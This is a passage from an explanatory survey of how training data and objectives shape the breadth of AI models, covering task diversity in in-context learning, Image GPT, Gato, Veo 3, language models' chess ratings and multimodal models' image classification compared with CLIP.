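Training can find the general method even when memorising has a lower loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising thousands of tasks takes a more complicated solution than a single general rule, and training favours simple solutions early on. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first generalised, then switched to memorising with longer training. The switch took longer when there were more tasks. Gibson and colleagues found the same reversal and proposed a second, higher threshold, above which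 the network never switches because it cannot reliably store and retrieve so many tasks.

### Which tasks they are

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that researchers use "task diversity" to mean either the number of tasks from one family or the number of different families. Raventós and colleagues varied only the first. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also found that the number of tasks had a large effect, in networks that learn to fill in columns of data tables from examples. A single table supplies many tasks, since any column can be the one to predict. Raising the number of tasks from five to tens of thousands, while keeping the same tables, improved performance on other tables from barely above chance to good.

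Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how much the training tasks differed. They used the same kind of problem, but each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and all the training directions lay within a chosen angle of a fixed one. An angle of 180 degrees would include every direction. Networks trained on angles below about 120 degrees failed outside their training range, while those trained on wider angles did well in every direction, including the exact opposite of the fixed one. Noisy data raised the threshold to about 135 degrees. In ten dimensions, an angle of 120 degrees already includes about 94 per cent of all directions, so the networks that succeeded were generalizing only to the small remainder.

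Transfer between families depends heavily on having a related task in training. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 1 to 16 tasks with whole numbers. They then trained each network further on 20 examples of a new task, which was to find the number just before a given one.

| Training before the 20 examples | Accuracy on the new task |
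|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including finding the next number | 72% |
| The same 8 without finding the next number | 17% |
| 16 tasks, including finding the next number | 21% |
| The same 16, with twice as much training | 36% |

Doubling the number of tasks from 8 to 16 hurt performance, partly because Meng and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, so each task got less. The 8-task network also learned little about other new tasks. After 20 examples, it scored 8 per cent at addition that wraps around like a clock, under 1 per cent at finding least common multiples and zero at sorting. These scores are averages of only three training runs, which varied a lot, but the differences are large. GPT-3's ability to do many tasks from a few examples may likewise depend on its training text containing something similar.

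### The same objective with pixels

Language models learn to predict the next token in varied text, so their breadth could come from the objective, the data or both. One way to find out is to apply the objective to other data. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), Chen, Radford and colleagues trained Image GPT, a network with nearly the same design as GPT-2, to predict the next pixel in a picture without any labels. They shrank each picture to between 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels, reduced its colours to a palette of 512 and fed in the pixels row by row.

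Image GPT could draw a plausible bottom half for a picture when given the top half. To test whether it had also learned to distinguish kinds of object, Chen and colleagues froze the network and trained a single layer to predict labels from its activations. This reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72 per cent on ImageNet, the latter with a version of 6.8 billion weights. Activations from the middle of the network gave the best results. Image GPT had therefore learned a great deal about objects by predicting pixels, but this required a lot of computation. OpenAI estimated that one version took about 2,500 days of computation on a single graphics chip, against 70 days for a different method with similar results.

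On its own, Image GPT could only continue pictures. People had to supply labelled examples and a new output layer before it could name what a picture showed, and it could not take instructions. It had the same training objective as GPT-2, but nothing in the pixels it trained on resembled a question followed by its answer.

### Gato: one network for text, images and control

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) went further in *A Generalist Agent* by putting very different tasks into a single stream of tokens. Their system, Gato, is a transformer with 1.2 billion weights. Text became tokens as usual, images became sequences of square patches, and button presses and robot joint positions became whole numbers. Gato trained on text, captioned images and recordings of expert programs performing 604 control tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. The loss counted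 only text and actions, so on the control tasks Gato learned to predict the expert's next action.

With random play scored as zero, one set of weights then reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It also captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. Its abilities were much more varied than those of any AlphaZero network.

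Gato was usually weaker than the specialists it copied, and its developers acknowledge that its answers in conversation were often superficial or wrong. It also did not match GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from a prompt, because recordings of control tasks use too many tokens for a useful demonstration to fit in the input. The developers instead trained the weights further on demonstrations of each new task. Gato's earlier training helped with some of these tasks but not with the Atari game *Boxing*. Its breadth came mostly from the 604 sets of recordings that people had collected for it.

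### Veo 3: new visual tasks from video training

A video generator provides a different test because it can take written instructions, but its output is video. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Veo 3, a Google system that turns a text prompt and an optional starting image into a short video. They gave it a picture and asked for a change that would solve a task, such as a mouse walking through a maze to the cheese. Without training it further, they tested it informally on 62 kinds of task and scored it on seven more, generating over 18,000 videos.

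Given ten attempts, Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of mazes on a 5 × 5 grid, compared with 14 per cent for its predecessor Veo 2. It could also outline objects and trace edges, although a specialised edge detector was clearly better. On visual analogies, it handled changes of colour and size but did worse than chance when the pattern involved reflection or rotation.

Google has not published Veo 3's training data, which may have included videos of similar tasks. The service also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and this model may have solved some of the problems. Wiedemer and colleagues found that a language model could not reliably solve several of the main tasks from the image alone. Counting the best of ten attempts also overstates the ability of a system that cannot tell which of its answers is right.

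Veo 3 starts from random noise and gradually removes it from the whole clip, instead of using next-token prediction. Comparing it with Image GPT suggests that next-token prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a broad model. Varied data and a format in which people can say what they want done seem to matter more. However, none of these studies changed one factor at a time, and Veo 3 is much newer than Image GPT.

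### Does training on language help with images?

The previous section considered replacing the first and last layers of a Go network and training only those on photographs. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, did something very similar with a small version of GPT-2. They gave it new input and output layers and trained only those, the weights that mark each item's position and some weights that rescale numbers between layers. Together these made up about 0.1 per cent of the network. The rest, including the attention layers, stayed frozen. For CIFAR-10, they cut each picture into 64 patches and fed these in as if they were words.

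The mostly frozen language model classified about 72 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. A transformer with random starting weights, frozen except for the same parts, reached about 62 per cent, and one trained entirely on the pictures reached about 70 per cent. Lu and colleagues found similar results in arithmetic and in predicting the shapes of proteins. They concluded that training on language produces methods of computation useful for other kinds of data. Even the best of these CIFAR-10 scores was low, because GoogLeNet reached 93.8 per cent on the same pictures in the tests by Goldblum and colleagues.

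In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) found that the frozen model had performed about as well as fully trained ones only because Lu and colleagues had not tuned the learning rate, the size of each gradient step. With well-chosen learning rates, networks first trained on language still did as well as or better than networks started from random weights on all the tasks, but only if all their weights were then trained. Language training can therefore give a network a good starting point for learning about images, but it still has to train on images.

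*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, describes a similar correction in forecasting. Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known systems for predicting time series, such as electricity use. The stripped-down systems were far smaller and predicted equally well or better.

### A photograph given to a text-only model

A text-only model would accept a photograph typed out as numbers, reading them as tokens. At the size ResNet-50 uses, each picture takes 150,528 numbers. But ordinary text almost never contains such a list followed by the name of what the picture shows, so training gives the model few examples that connect the two. The model's response would depend on how people write about lists of numbers. Format also matters a great deal for subjects that are easier to put into words. Rezaee cites an experiment in which changing only the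 description of a network of connected points changed a language model's accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

Prompting can only select among distinctions that a model learned in training. Dalla Riva proves that if a model with fixed weights gives the same output for two situations whatever the surrounding text, no instructions or examples can make it tell them apart. A text-only model may be able to describe a spaniel's ears in detail, but it cannot classify photographs of spaniels until engineers add an image input, usually through a vision encoder, and train the model to use it.

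## Language models as chess players

Unlike Deep Blue, which only played chess, a language model does thousands of tasks and has to compete with specialists when it plays chess. Chess is a convenient test because people already record games as text, so the model can play without changes to its input or output.

There are two common ways to write down a position. A list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", gives the history of the game, so the reader has to work out where each piece stands. Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, describes the board itself, one row at a time. For example, r1bqk2r means a black rook, an empty square, a black bishop, queen and king, two empty squares and another black rook.

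### Games against a random player

In *LLM CHESS* (2025), Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues had each model play 30 games as Black against a program that picked legal moves at random. On its turn, a model could request the board position, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it gave three invalid answers in a row or used up ten exchanges without moving. The table gives averages for ordinary language models and for reasoning models, which have extra training in writing out intermediate steps before answering.

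| Result against random moves | 15 reasoning models | 29 ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0% | 2.8% |
| Lost through invalid answers | 24.4% | 71.9% |

Some ordinary models could follow the procedure but not win. GPT-4o drew 27 of its 30 games, which lasted 195 half-moves on average, close to the limit of 200. In an earlier account of the project, Saplin reported that the chess engine Stockfish beat the random player every time, in 32 moves on average.

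Part of the difficulty came from the procedure rather than the chess. When the researchers included the board and the legal moves in the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 73 to 97 per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

Kolasani and colleagues then had the better models play an engine with adjustable strength. The best model, OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting, rated about 758 on the website Chess.com's scale, slightly above the average for players there.

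In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models play over 800 games, mostly against each other. They gave most models a list of legal moves, because the models could not play effectively without one. Several still chose illegal moves, in some cases more than 5 per cent of the time. No model beat Maia-1100, a network designed to play like a human amateur. The best reasoning models could say which piece stood on a given square and list its legal moves almost perfectly, so ignorance of the rules does not explain their losses.

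### Ratings in late 2026

Newer models play much better. The best-known contest is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle opened in August 2025. According to Chessdom, the models in Game Arena's first chess ranking played using only text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition. Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had taken the top two places by February 2026. Doroshenko (2026) recorded in *AI Benchmark Digest* that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview moved into first place in April.

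Game Arena ranks models against each other. ChessBenchLLM, an independent leaderboard, also has them play chess programs with known ratings on the website Lichess, which allows a rough comparison with people. A model that makes an illegal move gets one more try, and forfeits if that is also illegal. These are some of ChessBenchLLM's ratings from November 2026, with the reasoning setting in brackets.

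| Model | Released | Games | Rating | 95% interval | Legal on first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 13 | 2,243 | 2,038 to 2,449 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (medium) | Feb 2026 | 60 | 2,037 | 1,923 to 2,152 | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sep 2026 | 61 | 1,996 | 1,895 to 2,096 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | Nov 2026 | 11 | 1,867 | 1,637 to 2,098 | 98.2% |
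| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Sep 2023 | 118 | 1,643 | 1,545 to 1,741 | 99.6% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 27 | 1,334 | 1,079 to 1,589 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | Apr 2026 | 55 | 501 | 359 to 643 | 96.8% |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 204 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 86.9% |

The random player has a fixed rating of 400 on this scale, so GPT-4 does worse than random play. Illegal moves can account for much of that. GPT-4's first try at a move is illegal 13 per cent of the time. If its second try is equally likely to be illegal, it would fail twice in a row on 1.7 per cent of its turns, which forfeits the game, and so would forfeit about half of all 40-move games. It has actually lost 108 of 204 games.

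Language models' chess strength has not risen steadily with their general ability. GPT-5.5 is three years newer than GPT-4 and far more capable at most things, but its chess rating is well below o3's and more than 1,000 points below that of a model from 2023.

ChessBenchLLM estimates that Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2,132 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, which is the level of a strong club player. The grandmaster title requires 2,500, and a player rated 2,132 can expect to score about 11 per cent against an opponent with that rating. Chess engines are much stronger. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (Junkin and Nathanson, 2025) gives a rating of 2,831 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, and 3,642 for Stockfish, though Stockfish's rating comes from a separate list for engines.

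The top models' ratings may be too high. Eubos, a conventional engine the site uses as a yardstick, has a fixed rating of 2,357 and has won 63 of its 64 games there and drawn the other. A model rated 2,037 should score about 14 per cent against it. Unless most of those opponents were much weaker, the models have done worse against Eubos than their ratings predict.

### Why ratings from different pools disagree

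The Elo formula for the expected score of player A against player B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where *R* is a player's rating. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so adding 500 points to everyone would leave every prediction the same. Each group of players that meet each other, called a pool, therefore needs some convention to fix its scale. ChessArena starts every newcomer at 1,500, for example, while ChessBenchLLM ties its scale to programs that have played thousands of games on Lichess. The same player can end up with very different numbers.

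| Player | Opponents | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | Lichess players | 1,628 |
| Maia-1100 | The language models in ChessArena | 1,979 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | The language models in Game Arena | 1,415 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (medium) | Language models and programs, on the Lichess scale | 2,037 |
| A transformer trained on chess | Other chess programs | 2,299 |
| The same transformer | People | 2,895 |

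Maia's higher figure comes from Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Maia 1100*, a page that collects benchmark results. The figure is higher because Maia was playing weaker opponents, whose ratings started at 1,500, not because it had improved.

The developer of ChessBenchLLM expects language models to do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. The transformer in the table, however, did better against people, by almost 600 points.

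### Transformers trained on chess

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built that transformer, training networks of several sizes on positions that Stockfish had analysed. The networks have the same basic design as a language model but handle only chess, and they choose moves without search. Wizwand lists their results alongside those of other programs. The ratings all come from one pool, so they are comparable.

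| Player | Search during play | Rating against programs |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2,940 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,620 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value output only | No | 2,318 |
| Chess transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2,299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, move probabilities only | No | 2,224 |
| Chess transformer, 9 million weights | No | 2,054 |
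| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | No | 1,755 |

A specialist with 9 million weights was about 300 points stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which implies an expected score of 85 per cent.

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is also on ChessBenchLLM's list, so we can use it to roughly compare newer language models with these specialists. The largest chess transformer was rated 544 points above it in one pool, and Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 600 points above it in the other. The best broad model of late 2026 may therefore play about as well as a chess-only network from 2024. This comparison relies on one shared player and on Carbon's 13 games, and Carbon can write out its reasoning before it moves.

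A general language model can also become a specialist through further training. Junkin and Nathanson trained a version of Meta's Llama with 1.3 billion weights on positions labelled with Stockfish's best move. Training raised the share of positions in which it found that move from 0.6 to 58 per cent. They estimated its rating at 2,630, compared with 2,680 for a model based on Ruoss and colleagues' design. They took GPT-3.5's rating of about 1,750 from earlier work. The first two ratings come from games against weakened versions of Stockfish, so they are not FIDE ratings and do not show that Llama plays at grandmaster level. Llama's prompt also listed the legal moves.

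Training a model on chess does not have to weaken its other skills. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model that had ranked near the bottom of their list, on text about chess, then on games from ChessArena, and finally with rewards based on Stockfish's analysis. It became the best of the non-reasoning models that were given the legal moves. They report that it also improved at coding, mathematics and logic, which would be a case of transfer. But the ChessArena games it learned from included written reasoning by other language models, so the improvement may have come from practice in reasoning rather than from chess.

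### Learning chess or learning puzzles

Strong results on chess tests do not always mean that a model can play chess. For *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a very small network with 25 million weights, only to match positions with their best moves. Tang tested three versions of it on 300 puzzles that required forcing checkmate in one, two or three moves, and compared them with ChessGPT, a general model with 3 billion weights that other researchers had trained further on chess games and writing.

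| Model | Training positions | Puzzles solved | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles only | 13.3 million | 71.9% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, Stockfish games only | 54,681 | 2.1% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT, both | 13.4 million | 74.5% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT | Games, puzzles, commentary and websites | 16.1% | 83.7% |

ChessGPT's developers took its success at mate-in-one puzzles as a sign that it understood the rules. Tang argues that pattern-matching largely explains such scores, because KinGPT does better on the puzzles with far fewer resources.

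Tang removed the test positions from KinGPT's training data, so KinGPT must have learned patterns that carry over to new puzzles rather than memorised the answers. But every puzzle has a winning move, unlike most positions in a real game, so these scores are weak evidence of how well KinGPT would play a whole game.

The failure of the version trained on games is harder to interpret. It was trained on 54,681 positions, about 1/240 as many as the puzzle version, and went over each one thousands of times. Raventós and colleagues' experiments suggest that such training favours memorising. The result therefore cannot show whether game positions are less useful for training than puzzles or whether there were simply too few of them.

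Unfamiliar positions are a better test of whether a model has learned the game. For *Chess Puzzles* (2025), the research group Epoch AI generated 100 positions from games that began with six random moves by each side, which takes play away from well-known openings. In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40 per cent. Five human players, most with ratings between 1,700 and 2,400, solved between 40 and 75 per cent of samples that were slightly harder than the full set.

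Newer models do better, at least on ordinary puzzles. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55 per cent of 559 Lichess puzzles. The puzzles are public, so some may have been in the model's training data.

### Why broad models lag behind

Language models might play worse than chess programs because they have seen too little good chess, because text is an awkward way to represent a board, because they do not search, or because they learned to imitate games rather than win them. The experiments only partly separate these causes.

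The evidence is clearest that chess training as a whole improves play. Llama and Qwen3-8B both became far better at chess when researchers trained them on it, so the transformer design was not what had held them back. But the training changed the amount of data, its quality and the objective together, so these results can't be used to separate their effects. Having chess in the training data is not enough to make a model play well. OpenAI has said that GPT-4's data included games between players rated above 1,800, yet GPT-4 has a rating of 6 on ChessBenchLLM.

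One explanation is that models may be able to play better chess than a prompt brings out. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct continues whatever text it is given, including a list of moves, whereas most later models answer messages in a chat. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, relays a theory from the blogger Dynomight that presenting chess as a conversation makes the moves much worse.

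The notation also matters, though not for every model. When Kolasani and colleagues changed only how the board was presented, switching to FEN raised o4-mini's score from 73 to 95 per cent but made almost no difference to Grok 3 Mini, a model from xAI. Junkin and Nathanson found that Llama failed to learn during training until they stopped its software from merging neighbouring pieces, such as a pawn and a king, into a single token. They also trained two networks of the same size, one on FEN and one on lists of moves, and the FEN network did better. The difference may not be due to notation alone, because the FEN network could also use the whole input at once, while the other could use only the input up to each point.

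Leela Chess Zero, which uses AlphaZero's method, is rated 300 points higher when it searches with 400 simulations than when it uses only the same network's value output, and 400 points higher than when it uses only the network's move probabilities. But a lack of search cannot be the whole explanation, because the chess transformers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct without searching. They did benefit from Stockfish's search during training, because they learned from its analysis.

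Reasoning models can do something like search by writing out moves and replies. GPT-5.1 is rated 1,430 on ChessBenchLLM at its high reasoning setting and 487 with reasoning turned off. In ChessArena, nearly all models played badly when they had to move immediately. But a model can also use written reasoning to keep track of the pieces or check that a move is legal, so these results do not measure search alone. Kelly writes that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition", as people do, and points to the chess ideas in their written reasoning, but what a model writes is weak evidence of how it picks a move.

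None of these experiments isolates the effect of the training objective. A model trained to predict the moves in human games should also predict human mistakes. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes a game in which GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct reached a strong position, then sacrificed a rook for an attack that looked dangerous but did not work, much as a person might. Llama also learned by imitation, but it became far stronger because it imitated the chess engine Stockfish. Training with rewards instead of imitation does not guarantee success either. Lesort and colleagues cite work by Hwang and colleagues in which a general model trained by reinforcement learning stalled at solving 25 to 30 per cent of puzzles, perhaps because it could not keep track of the board well enough.

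### Calling or writing a chess engine

All the ratings above are for models that choose their own moves, although some receive a list of legal ones. A language model with access to Stockfish could play better than any human by passing the position to the engine and copying its answer. It would need to know how to use the tool, but almost nothing about chess. The combined system would have broad abilities and play excellent chess, but the model would play no better on its own than before.

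Tang tested something in between, in which RedPajama, a general model with 3 billion weights, proposed a move and a program using Stockfish either accepted it or explained the problem and listed the legal alternatives. With up to ten tries, RedPajama found an accepted move in 21 per cent of the puzzle positions, compared with 1 per cent on one unaided try and 2 per cent on ten. Tang presents this as a cheap alternative to chess training, but most of the improvement could have come from Stockfish's checking, with little chess skill from RedPajama. In a position with 40 legal moves and one right answer, ten different random guesses would include the right one 25 per cent of the time.

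Writing an engine requires more of the model, which has to produce working code for the rules, the search and the evaluation. It does not have to be good at choosing moves, just as Hsu did not have to be a strong player to design Deep Blue's chips. The engine would be as narrow as Deep Blue, but the model that wrote it could also write a checkers program. Success would be evidence of the model's skill at programming, which it can apply to many other problems, but not of how well it could play chess by itself.

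## Multimodal language models as image classifiers

A multimodal language model takes in images through a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers the language model can use. By 2024 such models could answer mathematics questions about a picture of a table or write the code for a web page from a sketch, but they were worse than much smaller networks at naming the object in a photograph.

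### From pixels to tokens

LLaVA, an open model whose training data are public, has the usual design. The version called LLaVA-1.5-7B consists of a vision encoder from OpenAI called CLIP, a language model with 7 billion weights, and a small network between them called the projector. It handles a photograph in four steps:

1. Software resizes the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 square patches.
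2. The vision encoder, a vision transformer, produces a list of numbers for each patch.
3. The projector, which has only two layers, converts each list into the format that the language model uses for tokens.
4. The language model receives the 576 converted patches, followed by a question such as "What type of object is in this photo?", and writes its answer one token at a time.

Inside a language model, every token of text is also a list of numbers, so the patches act as 576 extra tokens. Engineers usually start with a trained encoder and a trained language model. They train the combination first on images with captions, then on questions and answers about images. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now depends on a picture.

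### How CLIP matches images to names

CLIP can also classify images on its own. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. It learned from images paired with text through contrastive training, in which each update makes an image's vector more similar to the vector of its own text and less similar to those of other texts.

To classify a photograph, CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a spaniel" into a vector for every class on a list. The program then picks the class whose vector **t** has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector **v**:

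$$\cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{t}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{t} \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose each vector had only two numbers. The photograph's is (3, 4), the spaniel phrase's is (4, 3) and a teapot phrase's is (5, 0). The similarity to the photograph would be 24/25 = 0.96 for the spaniel phrase and 15/25 = 0.6 for the teapot phrase, so the answer would be "spaniel".

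An ordinary classifier has to be retrained to recognize a new class, whereas CLIP only needs a phrase naming it. CLIP is therefore much broader than a network trained to name 200 bird species, but it can only choose from a list and cannot write an answer to a question.

### GPT-4 and LLaVA against CLIP

Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, compared ten multimodal language models with two CLIP-type models on four collections of photographs. They asked each language model what was in the photograph, with or without a list of the possible classes, and marked an answer as right if it contained the correct class name. The table gives the results for when the models were given the list. CLIP-L is the encoder in LLaVA, and EVA-G is a larger model of the same type.

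| Model | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Flowers (102) | Cars (196) | Common objects (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.6% | 79.9% | 58.2% | 94.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 56.0% | 62.0% | 66.6% | 91.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 51.1% | 58.3% | 45.1% | 90.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | list too long | 10.2% | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| CLIP-L | 74.8% | 76.0% | 77.5% | 95.8% |
| EVA-G | 79.2% | 81.0% | 90.2% | 97.9% |

GPT-4 did slightly better than CLIP-L on flowers but was far behind on ImageNet and cars. LLaVA's results are more puzzling, because it contains CLIP-L and has at least 20 times as many weights. The names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes did not fit in LLaVA's input, so it was tested without them and got only 22.8 per cent of the photographs right.

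Some of the lowest scores reflect the marking more than the models' ability. Without a list of the accepted names, no model got more than 0.3 per cent of the cars right, although GPT-4 got 58.2 per cent right with one. A model that has not seen the list may recognise a car but not use the exact name that the marking requires.

### The search for a cause

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the reason, mainly in LLaVA, starting with the easiest things to change.

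**Prompts.** Three wordings of the question gave ImageNet scores between 19.7 and 22.8 per cent, so wording mattered little. Shorter lists of classes helped far more. LLaVA scored 46.6 per cent and CLIP-L 92.7 per cent when the list had 100 names, and 94.3 and 99.8 per cent when it had two. LLaVA still made more errors than CLIP-L, and the ratio grew as the list shrank, from about 7 times as many errors with 100 names to about 24 times as many with two.

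**Decoding.** This is the step that turns a language model's probabilities into an answer. Instead of letting LLaVA write freely, the researchers calculated the probability it gave to each of the 1,000 names and picked the highest. That raised its score to 35.3 per cent. However, a language model gives common words a high probability whatever the picture shows. To correct for this, they also calculated the probability of each name *c* without the image and ranked the names by

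$$t \, P(c \mid \text{image, question}) + (1 - t) \, P(c \mid \text{question})$$

If *t* is greater than 1, the second term is negative and lowers the scores of names that are likely even without the image. Suppose that for a photograph of a teapot, "cup" has a probability of 0.30 with the image and 0.25 without it, while "teapot" has 0.28 and 0.05. With *t* at 1.5, "cup" scores 0.325 and "teapot" 0.395, so the correct name scores higher. With this method, LLaVA reached 47.6 per cent, its best result without further training. Because the method needs a separate calculation for every name, the researchers tried it on only a sample of 1,000 photographs.

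The details that distinguish one class from another might be lost in the language model. To check, the researchers trained a linear probe, a single layer on top of a frozen network, as in the tests of Image GPT. A probe on LLaVA's last layer reached 77.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.2 per cent for a similar layer on CLIP-L itself. Most of the information therefore gets through. But the researchers trained the probe on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so its score does not show that LLaVA had connected this information with the right names.

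LLaVA's projector loses some of the image information. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, placed probes before and after it. Probe accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower after the projector on average across five datasets, and 6.6 points lower for bird species. They suggest that one reason is that training captions are less specific than the images, such as "a bird" for a photograph of a particular species.

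LLaVA's training objective is to write text rather than to score classes. To test whether this is a worse way to learn classification, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA further on ImageNet's training photographs, with the class name as the answer to a question. They changed only the projector's weights. LLaVA's score rose to 85.7 per cent, slightly higher than the 85.2 per cent for CLIP-L with a new output layer.

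| Test on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaVA, writing its answer | 22.8% |
| LLaVA, most probable of the 1,000 names | 35.3% |
| LLaVA, the same with a correction for common names | 47.6% |
| CLIP-L, matching images to names | 74.8% |
| Linear probe on LLaVA's last layer | 77.1% |
| CLIP-L with an output layer trained on ImageNet | 85.2% |
| LLaVA after fine-tuning on ImageNet | 85.7% |

The fine-tuned model has the same design and kind of objective as the original. The main difference is that it has trained on many more labeled photographs, so the original most likely scored low because it had trained on too few.

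The researchers also found more direct evidence by counting how often the name of each ImageNet class appeared in LLaVA's training text. LLaVA correctly classified 82.7 per cent of photographs in classes with more than 10,000 mentions, but only 3.0 per cent in classes with fewer than 10. The rank correlation between mentions and accuracy was 0.76, where 1 would mean that the classes rank in the same order on both.

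Rare classes do not seem to be inherently harder to recognise, since CLIP-L's accuracy had almost no relation to the same counts (a correlation of −0.13). The relation also disappeared in LLaVA after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked with captions as well as classification questions. On flowers, captions that mentioned the name gave 92.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.6 per cent for direct questions and answers.

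This diagnosis is convincing for LLaVA, but fine-tuning also taught the model which names ImageNet uses, so some of the improvement from 22.8 per cent came from learning to word its answers as the marking required. That cannot explain the whole difference, because LLaVA reached only 47.6 per cent even when choosing from ImageNet's own names. Nobody outside the companies that make GPT-4 and the other commercial models could do the same count, because the training data are secret.

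### How often a concept appears in training

Zhang and colleagues cite related work by Udandarao and colleagues (2024), who put their conclusion in their title: *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data: Pretraining Concept Frequency Determines Multimodal Model Performance*. "Zero-shot" means doing a task without training examples made for it, as CLIP does when it classifies from a list of names. An exponential need for data means that accuracy rises in equal steps only when the number of examples *n* is multiplied:

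$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

For example, if each tenfold increase in examples of a concept adds 20 points of accuracy, adding 60 points takes 1,000 times as many examples. LLaVA's two figures are compatible with such a pattern, since its accuracy was 80 points higher on the classes with more than 1,000 times as many mentions. If this pattern holds generally, a model trained on ordinary web data will do well on common things and badly on the huge number of rare ones, and more data of the same kind will improve its accuracy on the rare ones only slowly.

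Yu and colleagues asked LLaVA yes-or-no questions about bird species and found that it was right nearly 90 per cent of the time for some species and about 30 per cent for others. After they fine-tuned it on equal numbers of pictures of each species, it did well on all of them. But the species' names had hardly appeared in LLaVA's original image training, so Yu and colleagues attribute much of the unevenness to what the language model had learned from text before it was connected to an image encoder.

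### Learning names and answering questions

A model that cannot name an object may also fail at questions that depend on knowing what it is. To test this, Zhang and colleagues created ImageWikiQA, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs from ImageNet. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and replaced the name of the object with "this object". One question is about the traditional coat colours of the dog in the photograph, which depend on its breed. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4 could answer when given the object's name but could not guess without it.

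| Model and training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.0% |
| LLaVA fine-tuned on ImageNet only | 30.6% |
| LLaVA fine-tuned on ImageNet and its original conversations | 49.8% |
| LLaVA given the name of the object | 55.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.2% |

Fine-tuning on a mixture of ImageNet and LLaVA's original training conversations raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, about two-thirds of the improvement LLaVA got from being given the name. This looks like real transfer, since the added ImageNet examples only taught the model to name things, though repeating the conversations may have contributed a little.

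Training on ImageNet alone, however, made LLaVA worse at answering questions. Yu and colleagues found the same in InternVL, another open model. When they fine-tuned it on detailed categories after its general training, its score on questions about diagrams fell from 65.3 to 48.7 per cent, and on questions about documents from 42.4 to 20.4 per cent. When they mixed the two kinds of data equally, the scores were 65.0 and 41.1 per cent, and the model was just as good at naming birds. A model can therefore gain a specialist's skill without losing much of its breadth if its training still includes the other tasks.

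### Errors in ImageNet's labels

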